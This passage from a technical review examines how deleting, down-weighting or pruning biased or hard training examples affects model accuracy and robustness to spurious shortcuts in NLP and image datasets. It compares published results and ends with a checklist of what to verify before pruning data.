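Filtering beat both the random subset and the full dataset. However, Le Bras and colleagues tested only the non-entailment half of HANS, so the model may just have become less likely to answer "entailment". The filtered constituent result also had a standard deviation of 15.2 points. On stress tests and a set of diagnostic inference pairs, filtering raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, by at most 2.7 points compared with the full dataset.

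In the paper's best-known result, accuracy on SNLI dropped from 92.6% to 62.6% after stricter filtering left 92,000 training pairs. The researchers filtered the development set too, so the drop doesn't measure how deletion affects accuracy on ordinary data. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter probably removed many genuinely easy pairs and left a higher share of doubtful labels.

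Results were worse for images. An EfficientNet-B7 network without pre-training scored 20.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, after training on all of ImageNet. It scored 10.4% after training on the 40% that AFLite kept, and 8.5% after training on a random 40%. AFLite therefore chose better examples than random selection did, but removing the other 60% still roughly halved the score. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that language models can work with much less data because they are pre-trained.

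### Training on the most ambiguous third

Swayamdipta and colleagues instead selected the most ambiguous examples, meaning those for which RoBERTa-large's confidence in the correct label varied most during training. They trained a new RoBERTa-large on the most ambiguous third of each of four datasets and tested each model on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. WinoGrande asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, and WSC is a similar test of pronouns. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and Adversarial SQuAD adds misleading sentences to the text.

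| Training set, and test set from elsewhere | Ordinary test: all data | Random third | Ambiguous third | Test from elsewhere: all data | Random third | Ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, WSC | 79.7% | 73.3% | 78.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| SNLI, diagnostic pairs | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.2% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 63.5% |
| MNLI, diagnostic pairs | 90.2% | 89.8% | 90.1% | 65.0% | 64.6% | 66.9% |
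| QNLI, Adversarial SQuAD | 93.7% | 92.7% | 93.8% | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.9% |

Training on the ambiguous third improved out-of-distribution accuracy by about two points, and only WinoGrande showed a noticeable loss on ordinary data. This result is much better than RM's, though both methods discard most of the data. Ambiguous examples often include some that the model gets right for much of training, so the shortcut's answer is not wrong for all of them. The selection also avoids many mislabelled examples, because the model's confidence in their labels tends to stay low throughout training.

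The gains are small, though, and the SNLI and MNLI figures are the best of three runs. Most of these tests also do not target a particular shortcut, so something other than a weaker bias may explain the improvement.

Selecting the most frequently forgotten third of WinoGrande worked less well, with 75.5% on WinoGrande and 84.8% on WSC. The WSC score was slightly lower than with a random third. This fits the finding that forgettable examples are more useful in a second phase of training than as the whole training set.

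Swayamdipta and colleagues also found a limit to how much easy data they could remove. Training on ambiguous examples worked when the subset contained at least a quarter of WinoGrande. With 17% or less, the model did no better than chance, although it learned from a random 17%. When they replaced a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples, the model learned again and beat the random subset on WinoGrande, but replacing too many reduced performance. Easy examples therefore seem to help training get started, even if the model needs relatively few of them.

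### Do models use a shortcut whenever one is available?

The case for discarding biased examples assumes that the main model would solve them the same way as the biased model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MNLI and FEVER. They fine-tuned BERT as the main model, and for the biased models they used TinyBERT and a BERT model given only the hypothesis or claim. They then looked at the validation examples that both the main and biased models got right.

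To estimate which words a model relied on, they left out one word at a time and measured how much its score for the correct label fell:

effect of word *j* = score with all words − score without word *j*.

This gives a list of effects for each model. The two lists were compared using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the effects have the same proportions and 0 when the models rely on entirely different words.

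Suppose the hypothesis is "She never worked there". If the biased model relies only on "never", its effects might be (0, 4, 0, 0). A main model with effects (0, 4, 3, 0) relies mostly on "never", so the similarity is 16 / (4 × 5) = 0.8. A main model with effects (0, 1, 2, 2) relies more on the other words, so the similarity is 4 / (4 × 3) ≈ 0.33.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar used human judgements to set the cosine similarity below which the two models count as using different evidence, with a separate threshold for each combination of dataset and biased model. Two people examined 1,000 examples, 250 per combination, and judged from the effects of the words whether the two models had used similar evidence. They agreed on 87.5% to 90% of the examples that both judged. A random example they called similar has a higher cosine similarity than a random example they called different at least 92.5% of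 the time.

By this measure, the main model treated about a third of the examples differently from the biased model in three of the four combinations, and about half in the fourth, TinyBERT on FEVER. On FEVER, differences were most common for claims the evidence supports and least common for claims it refutes, where BERT tended to rely on the same cues as the biased model.

The human check shows that cosine similarity summarises the word effects well, but not that those effects capture how a model reaches its answer. For example, if either of two words is enough for the answer, removing one at a time may make both look unimportant. The comparison with the hypothesis-only model also leaves out the premise, so it can miss cases where the main model relies heavily on the premise as well.

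Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting these examples is "an unnecessary waste of training data". Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't retrain a model with the examples restored to full weight. They also acknowledge that a main model may treat an example differently and still use another biased strategy.

Even an example that the trained model solves properly can strengthen a shortcut during training. If a premise entails a hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words, the pair supports the rule that overlap means entailment, whichever words BERT ends up using. A better test would compare restoring the examples on which the models differ with restoring an equal number on which they agree. If the examples on which they differ were safe to keep, restoring them should improve ordinary accuracy without lowering accuracy on HANS.

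### Confidence regularisation

There is more direct evidence that down-weighting biased examples can reduce accuracy. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) examined a product of experts that had lost accuracy on MNLI and found that the loss came largely from the biased examples. Adding the biased model back at test time restored the lost accuracy but also brought back the poor performance on HANS.

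Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example in training. They first train an ordinary model, the teacher, and record its probability *p* for each label. They then soften these probabilities using β, the biased model's probability for the correct label:

new pⱼ = pⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−β).

Finally, they train a new model of the same kind to reproduce the softened probabilities. If the teacher gives the correct label 98% and the two wrong labels 1% each, the target for the correct label stays at 98% with β = 0, but falls to 83% with β = 0.5 and 44% with β = 0.9. The correct label is still the most likely, so the model can learn the answer without becoming confident in the shortcut.

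| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.6% | 61.1% | 85.8% | 57.9% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 69.2% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7% | 69.1% | 86.4% | 60.5% |

Down-weighting examples that look biased doesn't always reduce accuracy on ordinary data much. Confidence regularisation matched the product of experts on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. Part of its gain on HANS did not come from the biased model, because training on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities alone raised accuracy there to 64.4%. On FEVER, a simple reweighting based on phrases in the claims also did well, reaching 85.5% accuracy on ordinary data and 61.7% on FEVER-Symmetric.

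The results were weaker for paraphrases. The last column of the next table gives d′, an approximate measure of how well a model separates the two classes, calculated from the published PAWS accuracies.

| Method | QQP, paraphrases | QQP, others | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, others | PAWS, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% | 0.57 |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% | 0.55 |
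| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% | 0.49 |

Neither method seems to have made BERT better at separating the PAWS classes. Both made it answer "paraphrase" less often, and product of experts had the larger effect. Utama and colleagues attribute the loss on QQP to its strong overlap bias. Their biased model got 53% of QQP training examples right with over 80% confidence, compared with 12% in MNLI, which left many of the softened targets with little information about the correct answer.

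Adding counterexamples helped. With 2,500 PAWS pairs in the training data, confidence regularisation reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training on the same data.

### Removing the biased examples gradually

Another way to keep the easy examples is to reduce their weight during training. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, use a loss that amounts to

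−(1 − λσ) log p,

where *p* and σ are the main and biased models' probabilities for the correct label. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with λ = 1 it is reweighting by one minus the biased model's probability. In the gradual version, λ rises from 0 at the start to about 0.71 halfway through and 1 at the end. The model therefore learns from everything first and concentrates on hard examples later, much as in the forgetting method's two phases.

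Han and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own colour in 99.9% of the training images.

| λ | Accuracy when colours never match | Accuracy when 99.9% match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 throughout | 58.8% | 100.0% |
| 1 throughout | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Rising from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 99.6% |

Keeping 5% of the weight on the most biased examples was enough to restore ordinary accuracy. At that weight, 999 matching images together still count as much as about 50 images at full weight, against a single counterexample. This may explain why accuracy on images without matching colours was almost 10 points lower than with λ = 1. The gradual version avoided most of that loss.

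When 99.5% of the training images had matching colours, the gradual version scored 83.9% on images without matching colours, below the 91.3% for λ = 1 throughout. But on questions about photographs, it did better than λ = 1 on both kinds of test. It raised accuracy under a changed distribution of answers from 39.8% to 59.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 63.6% to 62.2%. With λ = 1, the two scores were 57.0% and 59.5%.

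### Several biases at once

Removing biased examples discards more data as researchers look for more kinds of bias. In *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) trained four biased models for question answering, including one that was not given the question. Across five datasets, the share of examples that at least one model solved ranged from 32% to 75%, while the share that all four solved ranged from only 1% to 23%.

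Wu and colleagues reduced the influence of an example only if every biased model could solve it, and gave less importance to biases that were common in the dataset. Combined with confidence regularisation, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 63.7% to 65.0% on Natural Questions, the training dataset, and from 34.0% to 36.4% on six other datasets. Confidence regularisation against word overlap alone lowered the share to 58.3% on Natural Questions and barely changed it on the other datasets, at 34.3%. A method that keeps every example can therefore still lower ordinary accuracy if it reduces the influence of too many of them.

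### Recent work on language models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare deleting biased examples with keeping them when fine-tuning a large language model. The closest recent evidence concerns methods that keep all the data. Korakakis and colleagues compared several of them using BERT on MNLI, FEVER and QQP, with five runs each.

| Method | Average ordinary accuracy | Average on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS |
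|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 50.7% |
| Product of experts | 86.5% | 61.0% |
| Confidence regularisation | 87.2% | 62.3% |
| InterpoLL | 87.4% | 67.1% |

InterpoLL mixes the internal representations of minority examples into those of biased ones. It also raised the accuracy of T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS. A biased example can therefore still be useful for training if the method weakens the shortcut in it.

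Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method of removing an unwanted direction from weight updates may have an advantage over deleting examples when nearly all of them are biased. They prove that, under their assumptions, the error in identifying the spurious factor shrinks as its correlation with the task grows. With deletion, a stronger correlation leaves fewer examples to train on.

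## What does pruning data by difficulty do to robustness and to rare groups?

Researchers who prune data usually want to save computation, so they delete the examples that a network finds easiest and check that ordinary test accuracy doesn't drop. It often doesn't, but accuracy on rare groups can rise or fall sharply. Deleting the hardest examples tends to lower accuracy on rare groups when a shortcut is strong, because many of those examples contradict the shortcut. In experiments with a weaker shortcut that no training example contradicted, deleting a few of the hardest examples made models more robust.

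### Deleting the least-forgotten images

Toneva and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network forgot them. They deleted growing shares of the images, least forgotten first, and retrained from scratch each time. Deleting 30% barely changed accuracy, and deleting 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell much sooner when they deleted images at random. They could delete more of the handwritten digit datasets with little loss of accuracy, up to 80% of MNIST and 50% of the version with scrambled pixels.

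Another of their experiments helps explain why the easy images are so dispensable. They trained a new network alternately on 5,000 images that the original network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had. The new network kept nearly all of its accuracy on the unforgettable images while training on the forgettable ones, but lost much more of its accuracy on the forgettable images while training on the unforgettable ones.

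Toneva and colleagues also deleted single blocks of 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set. Accuracy fell further the more often the network had forgotten the deleted images, except that deleting the most-forgotten images did less damage than deleting those ranked just below them. They suggest that some of the most-forgotten images are outliers or have wrong labels.

These results all measure in-distribution accuracy, which can barely change even when a model gets much worse on a rare kind of image. A fall of 0.2 points is about 20 more errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and the average doesn't show whether those 20 images have something in common. When Fazla and Hashemi trained on a random tenth of the bird photographs with spurious backgrounds instead of the full set, average accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 96.7%, but accuracy on the worst group fell from 81.2% to 62.2%.

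### Deleting the highest-scoring images

Paul and colleagues pruned CIFAR-10 with EL2N, the score based on a network's error early in training. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the images did not reduce accuracy. To test whether the highest-scoring images were the most valuable, they trained on a window covering 40% of the dataset, which they moved from easier to harder images. Accuracy rose as the window moved up, but the best window left out the roughly 500 highest-scoring images, or 1% of the dataset.

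When the researchers gave random labels to 10% of the images, the best window left out more of the top-scoring images. About 4,500 images would have had a wrong label, since a random label is right one time in ten. Leaving out the top scorers helped less when the researchers kept more of the data.

Accuracy dropped sharply when pruning kept only a small number of top-scoring images, and Paul and colleagues suspect that whole subpopulations had disappeared from the training set. They also warn against deleting high-scoring examples without a validation set, because a hard example may be the only one of its kind. Their scores probably identify such examples poorly, because on CIFAR-100 neither EL2N nor forgetting correlated with how strongly a network memorised each image.

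### Deleting hard examples that contain the shortcut

In most robustness benchmarks, nearly every example of a class contains the spurious feature. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, also studied cases where the spurious signal is weaker relative to the core one. In one, they trained a network to tell men from women in celebrity photographs. Some of the men in the training set wore glasses and none of the women did, so the network learned to treat glasses as evidence that a person was male. They then measured its accuracy on women with glasses.

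A biased model is of little use here. The network did not learn the photographs with glasses noticeably sooner than the others, even when half of the men wore glasses, so its early mistakes did not show which photographs had them.

To find out which examples teach a network a shortcut, Mulchandani and Kim drew a vertical line through 100 CIFAR-10 training images of one class, 2% of that class. They then added the same line to test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class. The network misclassified almost none of the test images when the 100 training images had been the easiest before the line was added, and almost all of them when the training images had been the hardest. Even with the easy images, the network relied on the line early in training but later stopped.

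They repeated the experiment with text. After removing every MNLI pair that contained a negation word, they added "never" to the end of 100 contradiction pairs, about 0.05% of the training set. They also added it to neutral and entailment pairs in the test set and measured accuracy on the worse of these two groups.

| Training pairs with "never" added | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
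| 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
| 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

In this experiment, easy examples contributed to the shortcut, lowering accuracy by 12 points, although hard examples lowered it far more. Mulchandani and Kim nonetheless conclude that easy examples do not contribute.

This is probably because an example affects training in proportion to the model's error on it. The model has much less error on the easy pairs than on the hard ones, so using "never" as a cue can reduce it less.

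Wrong labels could account for part of the effect. The 100 hardest of the 57,498 contradiction pairs may include many that are not contradictions. The original sentences in a mislabelled pair do not support its label, so the added word is the only general clue the model can use. The experiment does not separate mislabelled pairs from correctly labelled but difficult ones.

From the celebrity photographs, Mulchandani and Kim removed the hardest tenth of the men with glasses, which they put at 1% of the training set. Accuracy on women with glasses improved clearly, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Removing up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, brought no improvement. The paper gives the share of men with glasses as 10% in one place and half in another, so the number of deleted photographs is uncertain.

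That deletion required knowing who wore glasses. The practical version of the method deletes an equal proportion of the hardest examples from every class, without checking what they contain. Photographs with glasses occur at every level of difficulty, so the deletion removes the harmful ones along with other hard photographs. This also improved accuracy on women with glasses. On Hard ImageNet, a dataset whose classes share spurious features such as snow and trees, the network mistook fewer dog sleds for skis after the deletion. The researchers did not tune any settings for these results.

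When the shortcut is strong, the method needs group labels so that it can delete the hardest examples only from the groups that contain the spurious feature associated with their class. The table compares it with ordinary training and three alternatives. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, and last-layer retraining here uses training data balanced by group.

| Method | Uses group labels in training | Bird photographs, worst group | Bird photographs, average | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average |
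|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 78.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 90.2% | 97.0% | 71.5% | 82.5% |
| Pruning hard majority examples | Yes | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

Pruning did best on the worst group of bird photographs, by less than a point, and came second to group DRO on MNLI. Some of its gain on the birds may come from class balance, because Mulchandani and Kim also cut the two classes to the same size. Fazla and Hashemi's model reached 81.2% on the worst group with balanced class weights and no pruning. On MNLI, deleting easy negation pairs instead of hard ones did not help, so the choice of examples evidently mattered there.

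### Why does deleting hard examples help here and hurt elsewhere?

Tu and colleagues found that deleting counterexamples from MNLI removed most of BERT's resistance to the overlap shortcut, and Reif and Schwartz found something similar after deleting many more examples. Mulchandani and Kim improved robustness by deleting the hardest examples. These results are compatible because the hardest examples differ between the two situations.

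When a spurious feature provides a strong shortcut, a network quickly learns the examples that fit the shortcut, even if they would otherwise be difficult. The hardest examples are then mostly those that lack the feature or contradict the shortcut. When the shortcut is weaker, the feature has little effect on how quickly the network learns an example. The hardest examples then include many that contain the feature and whose other features are difficult to learn, and training on these examples leads the network to rely on the spurious feature.

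Mulchandani and Kim's experiments support this account of which examples are hard. When they drew a strong line through randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, almost all the marked images fell in the easier half of the dataset. When they drew a weaker line, the marked images were spread evenly across difficulty levels. The weaker line still misled the network on 13.8% of test images, compared with 58.0% for the strong one. In MNLI, where the negation shortcut is strong, the easiest quarter of the data contained almost half of the pairs with the spurious feature, while the hardest quarter contained only 15%.

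They infer from these distributions that deleting the hardest examples would not work against a strong shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi's accuracy figures support this. When they kept only the 10% of bird photographs with the lowest EL2N scores, worst-group accuracy was 39.9%, compared with 62.2% for a random 10%.

These experiments also differ in that their training sets contained no direct counterexamples to the shortcut. No woman in the celebrity training set wore glasses, only one class of CIFAR-10 images had the line, and "never" occurred only in contradictions. Deleting hard examples therefore could not remove a counterexample. If a few women had worn glasses, their photographs might well have been among the hardest in their class, and the practical version of the method could have deleted them too. Repeating the experiment with a few such women would show whether the method is safe when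 a weak shortcut does have counterexamples.

### Which classes lose the most data?

Pruning can also harm whole classes, even when the original dataset has the same number of examples in each. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) compared several pruning methods by their accuracy on the worst class. One method, dynamic uncertainty, keeps the examples for which the probability of the correct label varies most during training. It had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 with one of the networks, but its accuracy on the worst class was very low. When only a tenth of the dataset remained, some classes had no images left.

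EL2N and forgetting treated the classes more evenly, and forgetting tended to delete more examples from the easier classes. Forgetting also kept average accuracy higher than random deletion did until more than 60% of CIFAR-100 had been removed. But no existing method improved accuracy on the worst class much over training on the full dataset.

Vysogorets and colleagues use a simple model to explain why. Two classes are normally distributed along a line, with means −1 and 1 and standard deviations 0.5 and 1, and a single threshold separates them. With equal numbers from each class, the threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. A threshold at

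(μ₀σ₁ + μ₁σ₀) / (σ₀ + σ₁) = −1/3

misclassifies 9.1% of each, which is the best possible result for the worse class. Training will find this threshold if the class sizes are in the ratio σ₀ : σ₁, so the training set should contain half as many examples of the narrow class as of the wide one.

Random deletion within each class can produce that ratio without changing the shape of either class. Deleting the most typical examples, those near the class means, also removes more of the narrow class. It hardly moves the best threshold, though, because that depends on the examples close to it, which all remain.

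The remedy, DRoP, therefore chooses how much of each class to keep and then deletes at random within the class. If a first model gets a share rₖ of class k right on validation data, and d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, the share of that class to keep is

dₖ = d(1 − rₖ) / Z,

where Z is the average error rate over the dataset. Suppose two equally large classes have accuracies of 90% and 70%, and half of the data must go. The average error is 20%, so DRoP keeps 25% of the easier class and 75% of the harder one. If the formula asks for more than 100% of a class, DRoP keeps the whole class and shares out the surplus among the others.

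Deleting half of CIFAR-100 in this way raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% on the full dataset to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. Training on the full dataset with more weight on difficult classes raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. Using EL2N or forgetting scores to choose examples within DRoP's class quotas also made those methods' results more even across classes.

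A single class can contain both majority and minority groups. If DRoP sets quotas only by class, random deletion removes the same share of waterbirds on land as of waterbirds on water, so the background remains as reliable a shortcut as before. On the bird photographs, Vysogorets and colleagues instead shifted the balance towards the minority groups, which requires knowing each photograph's group. Worst-group accuracy improved to about the level of specialised methods such as Just Train Twice. Average accuracy fell sharply when 40% or less of the data remained, because most of the deleted photographs came from the large majority groups.

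### Pruning data for language models

Small language models also learn poorly from hard examples alone when little data is kept. In *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, Du, Song and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,200 models on hate-speech detection, commonsense questions and dialogue summaries. Methods that select difficult examples were competitive when they kept more than about 30% of the data. With less, the resulting models did no better than guessing at random or always giving the most common label. Swayamdipta and colleagues had found the same kind of failure with the most ambiguous examples.

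Methods also differ in which examples they treat as difficult. Du and colleagues compared a method that selects examples whose correct label gets a low probability from the model with one that selects examples far from the centre of their cluster. Each selected 30% of the data, and the two selections overlapped about as much as random ones would. On artificial data, the model classified most of the second method's selections correctly and by a wide margin, so they were easy by the usual standard.

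Pruning can remove most of a rare class. Only 10% of the examples in the hate-speech dataset were hateful. LESS, a method that selects training examples whose effect on the model resembles that of the validation data, chose very few hateful examples until it was keeping 90% of the dataset. Du and colleagues corrected this by requiring the selected data to keep each label's original share. The same rule can harm methods that select hard examples, because it stops them from choosing extra examples of the rare class.

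LESS did better than the other methods on a second hate-speech dataset that differed from the training data. It had the advantage of using validation data to select relevant examples, while a difficulty score depends only on the training set.

### Scoring the shortcut and the task separately

Common difficulty scores contain some information about which examples are in the minority. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* measured this with average precision, which is high when minority examples are concentrated near the top of a ranking. Ranking the bird photographs by forgetting gave 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random order. On photographs of cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor backgrounds, ranking by forgetting was hardly better than chance, at 35.9% compared with 30.4%.

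Fazla and Hashemi attribute this unreliability to the use of a single number for both the core feature and the spurious one. Their theory also covers several shortcuts at once. Early in training, the loss on an example rises only if

Σ βₘ(2αₘ − 1) over the shortcuts it contradicts > β_c + Σ βₘ(2αₘ − 1) over the shortcuts it fits,

where βₘ is the strength of shortcut m, αₘ is the share of examples that fit it, and β_c is the strength of the core feature. Suppose the core feature has strength 1, and two shortcuts contribute 1.5 and 1. An example that contradicts both has 2.5 on the left and 1 on the right, so its loss rises and it looks hard. An example that contradicts only the stronger shortcut has 1.5 on the left and 2 on the right, so its loss falls and it looks easy. This could hide many counterexamples in MNLI, where about half of the full-overlap ones also fit a negation shortcut.

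Their alternative gives every example two scores. It has four steps:

1. Train a biased model, and after each epoch give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss. This makes the model rely increasingly on the shortcut.
2. Freeze that model and train a second one with it in a product of experts, so that the second model has to learn what the shortcut does not explain.
3. Average each example's loss over the epochs, separately for the two models. This average is a cheap substitute for the memorisation score, which would require retraining without each example.
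4. Split the examples into two clusters by their losses under the biased model. Select from the high-loss cluster first, since it should contain most of the minority, and fill any remaining places from the other cluster.

The second model's score determines which majority examples fill the remaining places. If the subset is large enough, the method takes those with the easiest core features and leaves out those with difficult ones, the same kind that Mulchandani and Kim delete. If the subset is small, it samples from all levels of core difficulty to keep some variety.

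The table compares worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, after training on a tenth of each dataset. The last row uses all the data. The digits' colour matches their class in 99.5% of the training images, and the cars usually appear against a matching urban or country background.

| Training data | Birds | Coloured digits | Cats and dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest EL2N scores | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
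| Highest EL2N scores | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Random | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Random, balanced by group | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| Two-score selection | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |
| Full dataset | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |

On every dataset, keeping the easiest tenth of the examples was worse than keeping a random tenth. Keeping the hardest tenth worked well on the bird dataset and did far better than random selection on the digit dataset, so ordinary scores do not always fail. It did worse than random selection on the other two datasets.

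Those two failures may have occurred mainly because the models barely learned the task, rather than because minority examples were missing. Models trained on the highest-scoring tenth had an average accuracy of only 59.6% on cats and dogs and 56.6% on cars, where guessing would give 50%. The language models trained on too few easy examples had the same problem. The two-score method avoids it when it adds majority examples with learnable core features.

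Without using group labels, the method matched or beat group-balanced random selection on three of the four datasets and came within a point of it on the bird dataset. The evidence covers only image datasets with one main shortcut each. The method would be harder to apply to MNLI, where a biased model could learn the word-overlap and negation shortcuts together with part of the task.

### What to check before pruning

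To check for label errors, someone should inspect a sample of the examples that the score ranks as hardest. If most are mislabelled, correcting the labels fixes the errors without losing any rare examples among them, as deletion would. If correction would take too long, a validation set can show how many of the top-scoring examples to leave out, as in Paul and colleagues' window experiment. The validation labels need checking too.

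**Group counts before and after.** For every suspected shortcut, it helps to count the training examples that fit it and those that contradict it, separately for each label. A summary measure can miss the change that matters. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* measures bias as

P(feature | label) / P(feature),

and takes the largest value over all labels and features. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, this ratio is about 2.7 for full overlap and entailment in MNLI. Deleting all 261 counterexamples would raise it only to 3.0, the highest value possible when a third of the pairs are entailment. The count itself would fall from 261 to zero. Class counts are worth checking even if nobody suspects a shortcut, since they would have revealed the missing classes in CIFAR-100.

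A random-removal control should delete as many examples from each class as difficulty pruning does, so that a change in label balance isn't mistaken for an effect of difficulty. The comparison also needs several runs. In Fazla and Hashemi's results for cats and dogs, worst-group accuracy with the highest EL2N scores had a standard deviation of 19.6 points, so a single run could have been very misleading.

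Measuring how pruning affects robustness requires a test set on which the shortcut fails. Better group counts do not guarantee a more robust model, as shown by the classifiers trained on less biased subsets in the coreset study. Ordinary test accuracy is not enough either, since accuracy on QQP did not change when Tu and colleagues deleted the counterexamples that mattered for PAWS. Results should be reported separately for each label or group, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average, as they nearly did for RoBERTa on HANS.
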